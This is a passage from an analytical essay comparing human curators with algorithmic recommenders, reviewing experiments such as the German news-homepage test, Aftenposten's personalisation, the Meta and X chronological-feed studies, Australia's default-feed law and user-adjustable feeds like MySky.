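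People also disagree about whose taste should count. Reason says Chayka would replace algorithmic tyranny with "hipster hegemony", because he expects everyone to want art that is confrontational or mind-altering. The Sydney Review of Books asks who decided that challenging art is better than comforting art, and notes that curating one's own cultural life takes time and education that many people don't have. Chayka told Pini that he is an elitist about culture, though he also said that you can't really argue with a work that broadens someone's view of the world. His elitism is a reason not to put people who share it in charge of everyone's feed, even though it doesn't make his judgements wrong. A nurse who wants half an hour of gossip after work would do badly under a curator who thought she should want something else.

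The Sydney Review of Books also argues that blaming "the algorithm" lets companies avoid responsibility for what people chose to do, since Amazon has hurt bookshops mainly through predatory pricing and efficient delivery.

### Who pays the curator

Human curators have always been open to commercial pressure. Payola, the practice of secretly paying broadcasters to play particular records, was common enough in American radio to cause a national scandal in 1959. Listeners have trouble detecting these payments because a DJ who was paid to play a song sounds much like one who loves it.

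Pelly describes a subtler pressure at Spotify. In 2013 the company bought Tunigo, a firm that made playlists, and Tunigo's staff became Spotify's first in-house playlist editors. Editors typically tried a new song on a small playlist and moved it to a bigger one if few people skipped it. They also looked at how often users streamed and saved it. So people chose the songs, but partly by the same measures a recommender would use. Some musicians noticed that only their softer and more straightforward songs did well.

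By 2017 Spotify had a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied cheap background music for playlists with themes such as concentration or relaxation, often under the names of artists who didn't exist. Spotify paid lower royalties on these tracks, and senior staff encouraged editors to use them. Most editors disliked the arrangement, according to Pelly, who interviewed former employees. Spotify eventually hired a separate team for these playlists and told it to put metrics first. By 2023, hundreds of playlists were more than 90% Perfect Fit Content.

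The editors' taste did little to protect listeners here, because Spotify could hire other editors. YouTube's coolhunters had a similar experience. After Google bought the site in late 2006, executives began to favour videos that would keep people watching longer, and Quagliarello struggled to prove that her team made money. YouTube disbanded the team in 2010.

Evidence about playlist editors' own biases is more favourable to them. In *Playlisting Favorites* (2021), Luis Aguiar, Joel Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel studied how Spotify's editors had ranked songs on its New Music Friday playlists in 2017. If one group of songs later did better than others with the same rank, the researchers inferred that editors had underrated that group. They found that the rankings favoured independent labels and, less clearly, women, although people in the industry had suspected a bias towards the major labels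 and against women.

Whether this is a fault depends on the editors' purpose. An editor who ranks an overlooked singer higher than her likely streams would justify may be doing what Chayka wants. The study's test uses later success as its standard, so if quality differed between the groups, it would count any preference for quality over popularity as bias.

Curators who live on subscriptions, such as the newsletter writers and DJs whom Chayka admires, have a better incentive than a company selling advertisements, because they don't earn more when people spend longer reading or listening. But they still need to keep their subscribers, so they have a reason to avoid recommending anything too unwelcome. Subscriptions would also improve the incentives of someone running a recommender. Incentives seem to depend mostly on who owns a service and who pays for it, so the premise gives little reason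 to prefer people to software.

### Replace, supplement or direct

Even if all five premises were true, they wouldn't show that curators should replace recommenders, because curators with good software might do better than curators alone. Replacement makes most sense where the collection is small or the audience wants a person's company, as with a radio show or a bookshop's front table. At YouTube's present size, replacement would mean either ignoring many people's interests or hiring tens of thousands of people to watch videos, and the second option would still require software to sort their opinions.

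Chayka himself doesn't argue that human curators should replace algorithms. He told On the Media that algorithms are important for sorting information, and he praises the online radio station NTS and the Criterion Channel, a film service, for balancing human choices with algorithmic ones.

Adding human curators to recommenders is easier to justify than replacing the recommenders, because people need only do some parts of the job better. Platforms can give them different parts. At Flipboard, an app where Quagliarello now works, algorithms fill the feeds, but people also look after prominent ones such as news and politics. In a method Spotify calls "algotorial", editors assemble a large pool of songs and an algorithm picks from it for each listener. Flipboard's arrangement is better suited to catching a false story before many people see it. Spotify's lets editors put forward a song that has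 no listeners yet, though the algorithm may then recommend it to almost nobody. Neither arrangement guarantees that the company will let the editors use their own judgement.

A platform could also leave the selection to software and let people set its goals, whether those people are users choosing for themselves, editors deciding which subjects a news feed must cover, or a panel of citizens. Their judgement could then affect millions of feeds without anyone watching 720,000 hours of video a day. This works only if recommenders can be optimized for something other than attention, so anyone who proposes it has to reject the strong form of the first premise. It also wouldn't satisfy people who listen to a DJ partly for the DJ's company.

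## Editors and algorithms tested against each other

The case for replacing recommenders with human curators assumes that people choose better, and a German news site has tested one version of that assumption. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) compares how often readers clicked on articles that an editor chose and articles that an algorithm chose. Most of the detailed figures come from an earlier working paper with the same title (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021).

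### One slot on a homepage

The site had more than 20 million visitors a month, lived mainly on advertising and had no paywall. Its editors chose about 80 articles for the homepage and ordered them from top to bottom. For just over 20 weeks from December 2017, the homepage showed the editors' order on about half of all visits, chosen at random. On the other visits, the top three articles stayed the same, but an algorithm picked the fourth from the rest of the page, typically from ten places further down. The same person could see the editors' version in the morning and the algorithm's in the afternoon.

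The algorithm followed a method that Google engineers published in 2010 for Google News. It predicts which category of news a reader will click on, then shows an article from that category. In simplified form:

Category score = category's share of everyone's current clicks × (n × relative interest + G) / (n + G)

Here n is the number of the reader's past clicks. Relative interest is the share of those clicks that went to the category, compared with the share for other readers. G is a constant that keeps a few clicks from having too much influence.

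Suppose politics currently gets 30% of all readers' clicks, football gets 20%, and G is 10. A new reader has no past clicks, so the scores are 0.30 and 0.20 and the algorithm shows politics. Another reader has 20 past clicks, and reads football twice as much as other people and politics half as much. For this reader, football scores 0.33 and politics 0.20, so the algorithm shows football.

### When the algorithm won and when the editor did

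The fourth slot got about 28 clicks per 1,000 visits. When Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's visits under the two versions, the algorithm's picks got about 4% more clicks, or roughly one extra click per 1,000 visits.

A plain comparison of all visits gives the opposite result, with 1.1% fewer clicks for the algorithm. This is probably because the first method excludes people who came only once, who account for about 17 million of the 155 million visits. Since each visit was randomly assigned a version, the plain comparison better estimates how the slot's total clicks would have changed if the algorithm had filled it for everyone, while the 4% applies to returning readers. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, registered the study about a year after it ended, so they had not publicly specified in advance which comparison would count.

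Either average matters less than the variation behind it:

| Situation | Algorithm's clicks compared with the editor's |
|---|---|
| Reader with up to about 3 earlier visits | Fewer |
| Reader with about 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| 1–6 January 2018, when a bug froze the personal data | −11% |
| The fifth of days with the most unusual demand for news | About −3% |
| All other days | About +4% |

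(The last two figures are calculations from the working paper's estimates.)

The first row shows the cold-start problem again. The algorithm began to outperform the editor at around five visits, and after about 50 visits, more data made little difference.

The bug was that someone had written the year 2017 into the code. In January 2018, the software therefore looked for reading data from January 2017, which didn't exist, and fell back on what people had read in December. The algorithm did worse each day the bug went unnoticed, although the bug affected readers with long reading histories less.

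Surprising news also helped the editor. When German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics, the algorithm's slot drew fewer clicks to sports stories than the editor's did. The evidence from politics is weaker, because the algorithm still drew more clicks to political stories than the editor during the sudden turns in the coalition talks of early 2018, though its lead shrank.

Readers' choices also became less varied. To measure this, the researchers squared the share of a person's clicks that went to each category and added the squares. Someone who divides their clicks equally between politics and sport scores 0.5, and someone who reads only sport scores 1. For clicks on the fourth slot, this score was 6% higher with the algorithm. The increase grew with more visits and was larger for people whose reading was already narrow. But the slot received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so the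 effect on a person's overall reading was probably much smaller.

The published version's abstract omits the 4% and 18.5% figures and doesn't mention variety. It keeps the main conclusion, that algorithms can beat editors on average but do worse without enough personal data. It adds that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%, but this figure is a calculation of what is possible, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Carnegie Mellon University's account of the published study, Kizielewicz (2023), *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, reports that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones, which suggests that the average understates what a good editor can do.

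### What the experiment compared

Editors had chosen all 80 articles the algorithm could pick from and the three that appeared above its selection, so the experiment compared an editor with an editor assisted by software. It did not test how the algorithm would choose from everything the site published, or from the whole internet.

It also mixed the effect of judgement with that of personalisation, because the algorithm chose an article for each reader while the editor had to choose one for everyone. The fairest test of judgement is on new readers, for whom the algorithm had only general trends to go on, and there the editor won. For readers with no history, the algorithm's pick got about eight fewer clicks per 1,000 visits than the editor's, a large gap when the average was 28. The algorithm's advantage with regular readers came from tailoring its choice to each of them, which no editor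 could do for millions of people.

The more serious limit is that the experiment counted clicks, the measure that critics of recommenders object to, and nobody asked readers which articles they were glad to have read. Claussen and colleagues argue that clicks are a fair measure because the editors wanted them too: they watched the traffic figures closely, and the categories they promoted were the ones people read most. This shared goal makes the comparison fairer, but less useful for judging Chayka's kind of curator, who might put an important story in fourth place knowing that few people will open it.

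The method was also eight years old by the end of the test, and it distinguished articles only by category. A current system that analyses the text might identify a resignation as big news before many people have clicked on it. The editor's advantage on surprising days may therefore have shrunk since 2018, though the experiment can't show by how much.

Extra clicks on one slot may also mean fewer clicks on others. In a review of earlier trials, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's own 2010 test of the method produced 30% more clicks on recommended stories than its previous system, but no overall increase in clicks on the homepage. At the German site, clicks on other slots rose for readers with long histories and fell for new ones.

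Claussen and colleagues estimate that automating the whole homepage would bring in an extra $18,270 a month, compared with about $7,200 to employ a data scientist. The estimate assumes that every slot would gain as much as the fourth. If only the fourth slot gained, the same method would give about $550.

The researchers also checked whether readers were responding to the idea of a personal recommendation rather than to the article. They showed 1,413 German internet users mock homepages on which the fourth article was labelled "Recommended for you", labelled as the editor's choice, or left unlabelled. The articles were chosen at random, and neither label changed how often people clicked. This is mild evidence that people don't value a human choice for its own sake. But the editor was anonymous, unlike a favourite DJ, and the paid participants were looking at year-old news, so they had little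 reason to care who had picked it.

### Newer comparisons

No published field experiment seems to have compared yet how satisfied people said they were after randomly receiving an editor's selection or an algorithm's. The closest studies measure variety, and not all of their results match those of the German study.

Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, 2020) studied more than 1,200 readers of a Dutch financial newspaper. People read a more varied selection of articles with a recommender than with the editors' ranking, and their reading covered more of what the newspaper published. The researchers then made the recommender favour newer articles, because the newspaper's editors valued a fast-changing page. This did not make its recommendations less accurate.

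Holzleitner and colleagues, some of whom work for the newspaper's owner, tested a light form of personalisation at Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper. For 34 days from the end of November 2023, about 58,000 subscribers using the paper's mobile app saw either the usual ranking or one in which personal predictions made up 20% of each article's score.

| Measure | Usual ranking | With 20% personalisation |
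|---|---|---|
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Articles clicked per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Share of seen articles clicked | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Seconds spent per click | 103 | 105 |
| Share of clicks on the most popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

The main result is a 14.6% rise in the click rate, mostly because people scrolled past fewer articles. They clicked on only 1.2% more. The researchers think readers found what they wanted with less effort, which is plausible because people didn't click less. But seeing fewer articles is also a drawback for a newspaper that wants readers to notice stories they weren't looking for.

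Clicks were also spread slightly more evenly across the paper's sections. This need not contradict the German result, because Holzleitner and colleagues measured variety across all readers together. If one subscriber reads only football and another reads only politics, their combined reading is balanced. Personalisation can therefore widen what an audience reads as a whole while narrowing what each person reads. The usual ranking was also produced by an algorithm, though one that used no personal data, so the experiment is evidence about personalisation more than about editors.

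Studies that compare one algorithm with another suggest that variety needn't reduce engagement. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) state their result in their title, *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) found that a fairly simple method did well on both engagement and measures of public value on a public service media platform, although a more modern one had looked likely to predict best. On a music streaming service, however, models trained to raise listeners' satisfaction succeeded but reduced variety, according to a chapter of *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021). Rewarding the system directly for variety gave the best compromise.

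### Who decides what in a hybrid

Editors and software divide the work on Aftenposten's front page in several ways. Editors place the first four articles by hand, plus three or four further down, so everyone sees the same top stories, including readers who rarely click on such news. Software fills as much as 90% of the page, but only with articles that editors have approved, and the editors' rules require a minimum number of certain kinds of article, such as opinion pieces.

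Spotify's "algotorial" playlists also start from an editor's pool. According to Spotify's *Humans + Machines*, the editor first imagines a particular need, such as music for a road trip.

Editors can also influence the ranking itself. At Aftenposten, journalists give each article a news value when they publish it, and this feeds into its score for recency. The other shared scores measure popularity and how well the article has done on the front page. Without personalisation, the three have weights of 50% for popularity and 25% each for the others. With it, they keep four fifths of their influence and the personal score gets the rest. Here is how that might work for a reader who loves chess:

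| Article | Popularity | Recency | Front-page record | Personal score | Total without personalisation | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 | 72.5 | 62 |
| Chess final | 50 | 70 | 60 | 95 | 57.5 | 65 |

The chess final overtakes the interest rates story for this reader. But all the scores run from 0 to 100 and personalisation has a weight of 20%, so an article that leads by more than 25 points on the shared scores stays ahead whatever the reader's tastes. A team that included newsroom staff chose this weight cautiously, because too much personalisation could hide major news from people who don't usually read about the subject.

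Human judgements of quality can also limit what an algorithm recommends. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2021 study of Japan's most popular news app, in which low-quality articles often got many clicks but people were less likely to finish them. Researchers classified articles with the help of experts and rules of thumb, then limited some users' recommendations to the high-quality ones. In a very large A/B test, this raised click rates and advertisers' sales. This helps answer the claim that software can't take quality into account, though the experts' standards had to be simplified into rules crude enough to apply to every article.

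Some hybrids also let listeners hear from the editors. Spotify has introduced a weekly feature in the United States in which its music editors discuss new releases before the app offers personal recommendations. In *Yes, Human Curation Still Matters for Real Fans*, a commentary from a media research firm, Fisher says the company's New Music Friday playlist now shows curators explaining their picks on camera. Fisher takes this as an admission that the algorithm isn't enough for the keenest fans. That may be right, but no published test shows whether the explanations change what people listen to or how much they like it.

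### Steering a recommender towards an editorial mix

Editors can also decide the overall mix and leave every individual choice to software. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called NAILS, which adjusts an existing recommender's predictions without any retraining.

The method has three steps:

1. Add up the recommender's predicted clicks across all readers to find each category's current share.
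2. Divide the share the editors want by the current share. This gives a multiplier for each category.
3. Multiply every article's predicted chance of a click by its category's multiplier, then rescale each reader's numbers so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the predicted clicks are 40% crime, 20% news and 40% entertainment, and the editors want 25%, 35% and 40%. The multipliers are then 0.625, 1.75 and 1. With one article of each kind, two readers' predictions change as follows:

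| Article | Typical reader, before | Typical reader, after | Crime fan, before | Crime fan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 50% | 32% | 80% | 66% |
| News | 20% | 36% | 8% | 18% |
| Entertainment | 30% | 31% | 12% | 16% |

The news article moves to the top for the typical reader, while the crime fan still sees crime first. A setting called λ controls how strong the change is by mixing the old and new predictions. At a λ of 0.5, the typical reader's figures would be 41% for crime, 28% for news and 31% for entertainment, which would put crime back on top.

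Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on stored data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, with 155 candidate articles for each list of ten. They tried two targets: the mix of categories in the lists of articles that editors had made available, and an equal share for every category. They compared NAILS with CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list one article at a time to fit the target. The table shows each method at the setting that brought it closest to the target. Mismatch is averaged over individual readers, and 0 is a perfect fit.

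| Result | No steering | NAILS | CaliRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Mismatch with equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |
| Candidate articles recommended to anyone, editors' mix | 88% | 92% | 85% |
| Candidate articles recommended to anyone, equal shares | 88% | 86% | 77% |

By this measure, NAILS barely moved individual lists towards the editors' mix. This is partly deliberate, because the method is designed to change the total across all readers while letting those who like crime stories keep most of them. The researchers report that it brought the combined recommendations close to the target. An editor who wants the newspaper as a whole to promote fewer crime stories might therefore prefer NAILS, while one who wants every reader to see some politics would do better with CaliRec.

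With equal shares as the target, the mismatch for NAILS was lowest at a steering strength (λ) of 0.3. It rose at higher settings, perhaps because large multipliers let rare categories fill whole lists. An editor would therefore have to check the results rather than simply turn the setting up.

Steering towards the editors' mix slightly improved the system's ability to rank articles people had clicked on above ones they hadn't, while steering towards equal shares generally made it worse. So an editorial goal doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but some goals will. These results come entirely from past clicks, and the researchers say live tests are still needed to establish the long-term effects. No editor set the target for the editors' mix. The researchers inferred it from how many articles of each kind were available, but a newspaper may publish a lot of crime stories without wanting to promote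 them in proportion. The method also can't tell a careful political report from a careless one unless somebody labels them as such.

### The New York Times home page

The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page. Algorithms help fill nearly half of the page, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), an article by one of the newspaper's data scientists. The New York Times' help page, *Personalization*, says that editors help decide what software may personalise, and that the paper still aims to offer a shared judgement of the most important news.

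For each section of the page that uses an algorithm, editors choose a pool of stories or set rules for assembling one. The algorithm ranks the pool by how likely people are to engage with each story, and can take a reader's location or history into account. It can also use a measure of importance, based on either editors' rankings or how long a story has held a prominent place. Finally, the system applies rules agreed with the newsroom, such as moving down stories the reader has already opened.

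The Times added several controls because editors weren't comfortable with the first versions. Editors can pin a story to the top for everyone, or boost it so that it starts at the top and sinks at a speed they set. They can also address cold start directly by guaranteeing each story a minimum number of appearances before the algorithm takes over. A higher minimum can reduce engagement, so editors and engineers use A/B tests to help them choose it together.

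The system moved stories out of sight once a person had read them, so journalists couldn't find their own on the page. The engineers built a browser extension that shows editors every story in a pool and the different versions of the page under test.

After the Times automated its prominent features section in spring 2024, editors had to make a third fewer daily updates. Engagement, which the section was explicitly meant to increase, also rose, though the article gives no figure. Times editors have much more control than Facebook's Trending team had, but they use some of it to try to increase engagement, as a recommender would.

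## Chronological feeds and feeds that users set themselves

The New York Times' editors can overrule their ranking algorithm, but social media platforms have no newsroom to do the same. Two other proposals would give a platform's ranking algorithm less control over what people see. One is to stop ranking posts and show people the newest ones from the accounts they follow. The other is to keep the algorithm but let users set its goals.

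### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics and Meta researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned consenting American adults to either the usual ranked feed or a chronological, newest-first feed for three months, and surveyed them about their political attitudes and knowledge.

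Participants with a chronological feed spent about 21% less time on the apps than those with the usual ranked feed. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that the ranked-feed group spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives the reduction as 73%, but that figure compares the ranked-feed group with average users.

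Some of the time went to other apps. Iyer reports that over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok (a 36% increase) and 5.6 hours on YouTube (a 20% increase). Both apps rely heavily on recommenders, so removing the ranking from one platform may partly shift people to another platform's ranker.

The feeds also contained different posts:

| Kind of post | Share of Facebook feeds | Change with newest-first order | Share of Instagram feeds | Change with newest-first order |
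|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

If the shares in the table describe the ranked feeds, chronological order raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources that people saw on Facebook from about 2.6% to 4.4%, and lowered the share of uncivil posts from 3.2% to 1.8%. Facebook's ranking therefore showed people less of one kind of bad content but more of another. Chronological order also reduced the share of Facebook posts from politically like-minded sources (from 53.7% to 48.1%) and from opposing ones (from 20.7% to 18.7%), because people saw more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences.

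Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, affective polarization, polarization over issues or other key attitudes. Jennifer Pan, who helped lead the study, concluded that it is "no silver bullet" for problems such as polarization.

This does not prove that ranking has no political effect. Three months may be too short for an effect to appear. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking influenced which posts those friends saw and passed on. Meta had no power to censor the findings, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the company had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

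### Turning X's ranker on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when people start using a ranked feed, which the Meta study couldn't test. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov. Of these users, 76% used the ranked "For you" feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study, and 4,965 people completed it.

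This amounted to two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers could compare those who switched to the ranked feed with those who didn't. Among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, they could measure the effect of leaving it. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with an asterisk marking results statistically significant at the 5% level.

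| Outcome | Turning the ranker on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2* | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |

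Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the ranker on moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events combined. That is several times the effect that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had on polarization, though the two studies measured different things. Turning the ranker off had almost no effect on these views. The group that had it turned off was about three times as large as the group that had it turned on, so the experiment would probably have detected a shift of similar size back to the left. Neither change altered affective polarization, party loyalty or well-being.

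The researchers had some participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their ranked feed and the first 100 in their chronological feed. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological feed.

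The ranker promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones, but users new to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists and no more liberal ones. Most of the change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views barely changed. So the effect appears to depend on both what X promoted and which users found it persuasive.

The study shows that a feed algorithm can shift political opinions within two months. X has changed its ranker repeatedly since 2023, so its current algorithm may not shift opinions in the same direction or by as much.

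### Why switching off didn't undo the effect

The new follows may explain this. People using the ranked feed found accounts they liked and followed them, so posts from those accounts still appeared if they later switched to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at what people's chronological feeds would have contained after the experiment. The share from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had never switched.

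This helps reconcile the two studies. The Meta experiment only removed ranking, and many of its participants had used ranked feeds for years. If the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed and what they thought, a few months without it might not have changed much. The Meta result is therefore consistent with the algorithm having either no political effect or a lasting one.

Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people stop using a platform also fit this explanation. Leaving Facebook for a while in 2018 reduced political polarization, perhaps because people stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm's ranking.

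This explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who seek out a different feed may also have personality traits that make them respond differently. The platforms also differ. X is more political than Facebook or Instagram, and many of the people someone follows on Facebook are friends whom no algorithm suggested. The two studies also conflict less than the headlines suggest, since neither found an effect on affective polarization.

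If the explanation is right, a chronological feed can't undo the ranker's influence on whom long-standing users follow. It would help new users more, because they haven't yet followed any recommended accounts. A platform could help existing users by listing the accounts they followed after seeing them recommended and offering to remove any they no longer want.

### Australia's law on default feeds

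Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026. Its provisions on feeds are easy to misdescribe. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said that the algorithm would not be an "opt-in" default, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) nevertheless described the draft that the government published in September as a move to make algorithms opt-in, with a switch to chronological defaults.

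The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) says platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, with or without personal recommendations. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but may return people to recommendations the next time they open the app. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) explains that under the plan, someone who chooses the followed accounts would see them first every time.

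This isn't in force yet. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law and is still consulting on the rules for which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work. GeekRadar points out that choosing followed accounts doesn't determine the order of their posts, although The Nightly describes the option as chronological. Unless the rules require newest-first order, a platform might be able to offer a "following" feed that software still ranks, as it does on Instagram's main feed.

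Under the wider law, the maximum fine for a breach of the duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Users can also sue platforms, as Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*.

Critics disagree about whether Australia's plan to give users a choice of feeds goes too far or not far enough. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred a default without algorithmic recommendations. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US government said in September it was worried about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The plan requires neither for everyone.

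The option the experts preferred would probably have changed more people's feeds, because many people keep the default. Only 24% of the X users in the 2023 experiment had chosen the chronological feed. A notification that asks everyone directly might persuade more people to switch, but that will depend largely on its wording and on what happens to users who dismiss it.

### Whoever posts most gets the most space

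The standard objection to chronological feeds is that they favour accounts that post constantly. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, where 49 post once a day and one posts 30 times. That one account supplies 30 of the day's 79 posts, or 38% of the feed. If the people running other accounts notice, they have a reason to post more often too. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that chronological feeds can reward spamming, and DiResta and Kramer add that these feeds make it hard to discover interesting people outside one's network.

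A platform could fix much of the first problem without predicting anything. If it showed at most three posts a day from each account, the busiest account would supply 3 of 52 posts, or about 6%. But some accounts post often for good reasons. Posts from news organizations made up more than twice as large a share of X's chronological feed as of its ranked feed, probably in part because these organizations publish all day. A strict limit would remove many of their stories, including late updates to important ones.

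Discovery is harder to fix, because a chronological feed introduces someone new only when a followed account reposts them. A newcomer with no followers would have to find readers some other way. City pop's American revival, which depended on YouTube's recommender, would have been much less likely on a site that showed people only their subscriptions.

According to Hutchinson, Meta and other platforms have repeatedly objected that people claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but then use them less. The Meta experiment supports the claim about use, but lower use doesn't show that people were worse off. In the model of two selves, people spend less time on a feed if it becomes less valuable to them, but also if it becomes less moreish, which could be an improvement. Neither experiment measured whether people were glad of the time they had spent. On X, switching feeds had no significant effect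 on well-being, so there is no sign of a large benefit or loss.

### MySky's sliders

Many people would like some ranking, but not the ranking that a platform has chosen for them. MySky, the feed that DiResta helped build, lets Bluesky users adjust each stage of the process. DiResta and Kramer describe three sets of controls:

- Sources determine where posts come from. One published example takes 30% from followed accounts, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also choose how far back the feed should look.
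- Ranking determines how much weight to give to two scores, one for how likely the user is to engage with a post and the other for how constructive it is. A separate slider controls the amount of politics.
- Diversification penalizes repeated authors and topics.

The ranking sliders let users set part of the value formula, so a user can decide whether a quarrel should rank above a patient explanation. Platforms make the same kind of decision for all their users, usually without showing it to them.

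Users can decide how much constructiveness matters, but MySky's developers decide what counts as constructive and which software measures it. Someone who thinks angry posts about injustice are constructive can't change the slider's definition to include them. The developers acknowledge that no algorithm is free of values. That is a good reason to show people the settings, but the developers' own definitions also reflect values.

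More than 60,000 people a day use MySky, a respectable number for a new tool on a fairly small network. But we can't infer much from it about how many people want to adjust a feed, because these users went looking for an alternative and the figure includes people who read the feed but never touch a slider.

### Controls on Instagram and Facebook

Meta has also given users more control. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people the topics that the system predicts they like, based on their activity, and lets them change the list. Meta first tested the tool on Reels in October 2025, extended it to Explore in April 2026, and brought it to the main feed in June, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

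Facebook has a similar list, and in October 2026 it began letting people describe what they want in their own words. According to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), the system is meant to respond immediately, both in the main feed and in Reels. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. The answers could make these taps less ambiguous, since someone who rejects a cookery video might be tired of cooking or might only dislike the presenter's shouting.

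These tools give users a different kind of control than MySky does. A list of topics corrects the system's estimate of someone's interests but doesn't change the goal of the ranking. A user who asks for more gardening and less football could still get whichever gardening videos are hardest to stop watching. Plain-language requests could in principle do more, because people can ask for calmer videos or fewer arguments. Researchers have shown that language models can rerank recommendations to follow such requests, but a platform's ranker may not give them enough weight to override a strong prediction of engagement.

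Answering that question would require an audit with a comparison group, because people's feeds change anyway. Descriptions of the tools and a user's impression that the feed has improved aren't enough. Suppose football makes up 10% of the feeds of people who want less of it. Half of them, chosen at random, remove football from their list of interests, and a month later it makes up 4% of their feeds. If it has also fallen to 8% for the other half because the season has ended, removing it from the list reduced football by four percentage points, not six. The audit should also continue for several months, since a system that keeps learning from clicks might gradually bring football back.

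Auditors would also need to know how many people use each control and how often. Even a control that works perfectly does little for users who never find it. Only a fraction of users set preferences, and the default settings matter more for everyone else.

### Training an algorithm by ignoring it

People can also try to steer a feed without special tools, by skipping what they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a theoretical paper published in October 2025, works out when this succeeds. It builds on the model of two selves, in which a reflective self decides whether to start each recommended item and an impulsive self then determines how long the user stays with it.

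One of the paper's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The streaming service aims for long listening sessions and can't observe how much work the user gets done. If the user starts the singer's songs whenever they come up, and listens to them for longer than calm music, the service will keep playing them.

To change this, the user has to refuse the tempting songs often enough that calm music becomes better for the service. If the singer's songs keep the user listening for ten minutes on average and calm music for four, the user must accept fewer than 40% of the tempting recommendations, since 40% of ten minutes is four minutes. With each refusal, the user gives up something they would have somewhat enjoyed.

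Refusing is therefore an investment. Suppose the user gets a value of 4 from each tempting item and 5 from each item they would prefer on reflection, and that one refusal is enough to change what the algorithm recommends. Over T recommendations, the two strategies are worth:

Accept everything = 4 × T

Refuse the first item = 0 + 5 × (T − 1)

The strategies are equal at five recommendations, and refusing is better over any longer period. The general rule is that a user should refuse only if they care about more than this many recommendations:

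Critical horizon = value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

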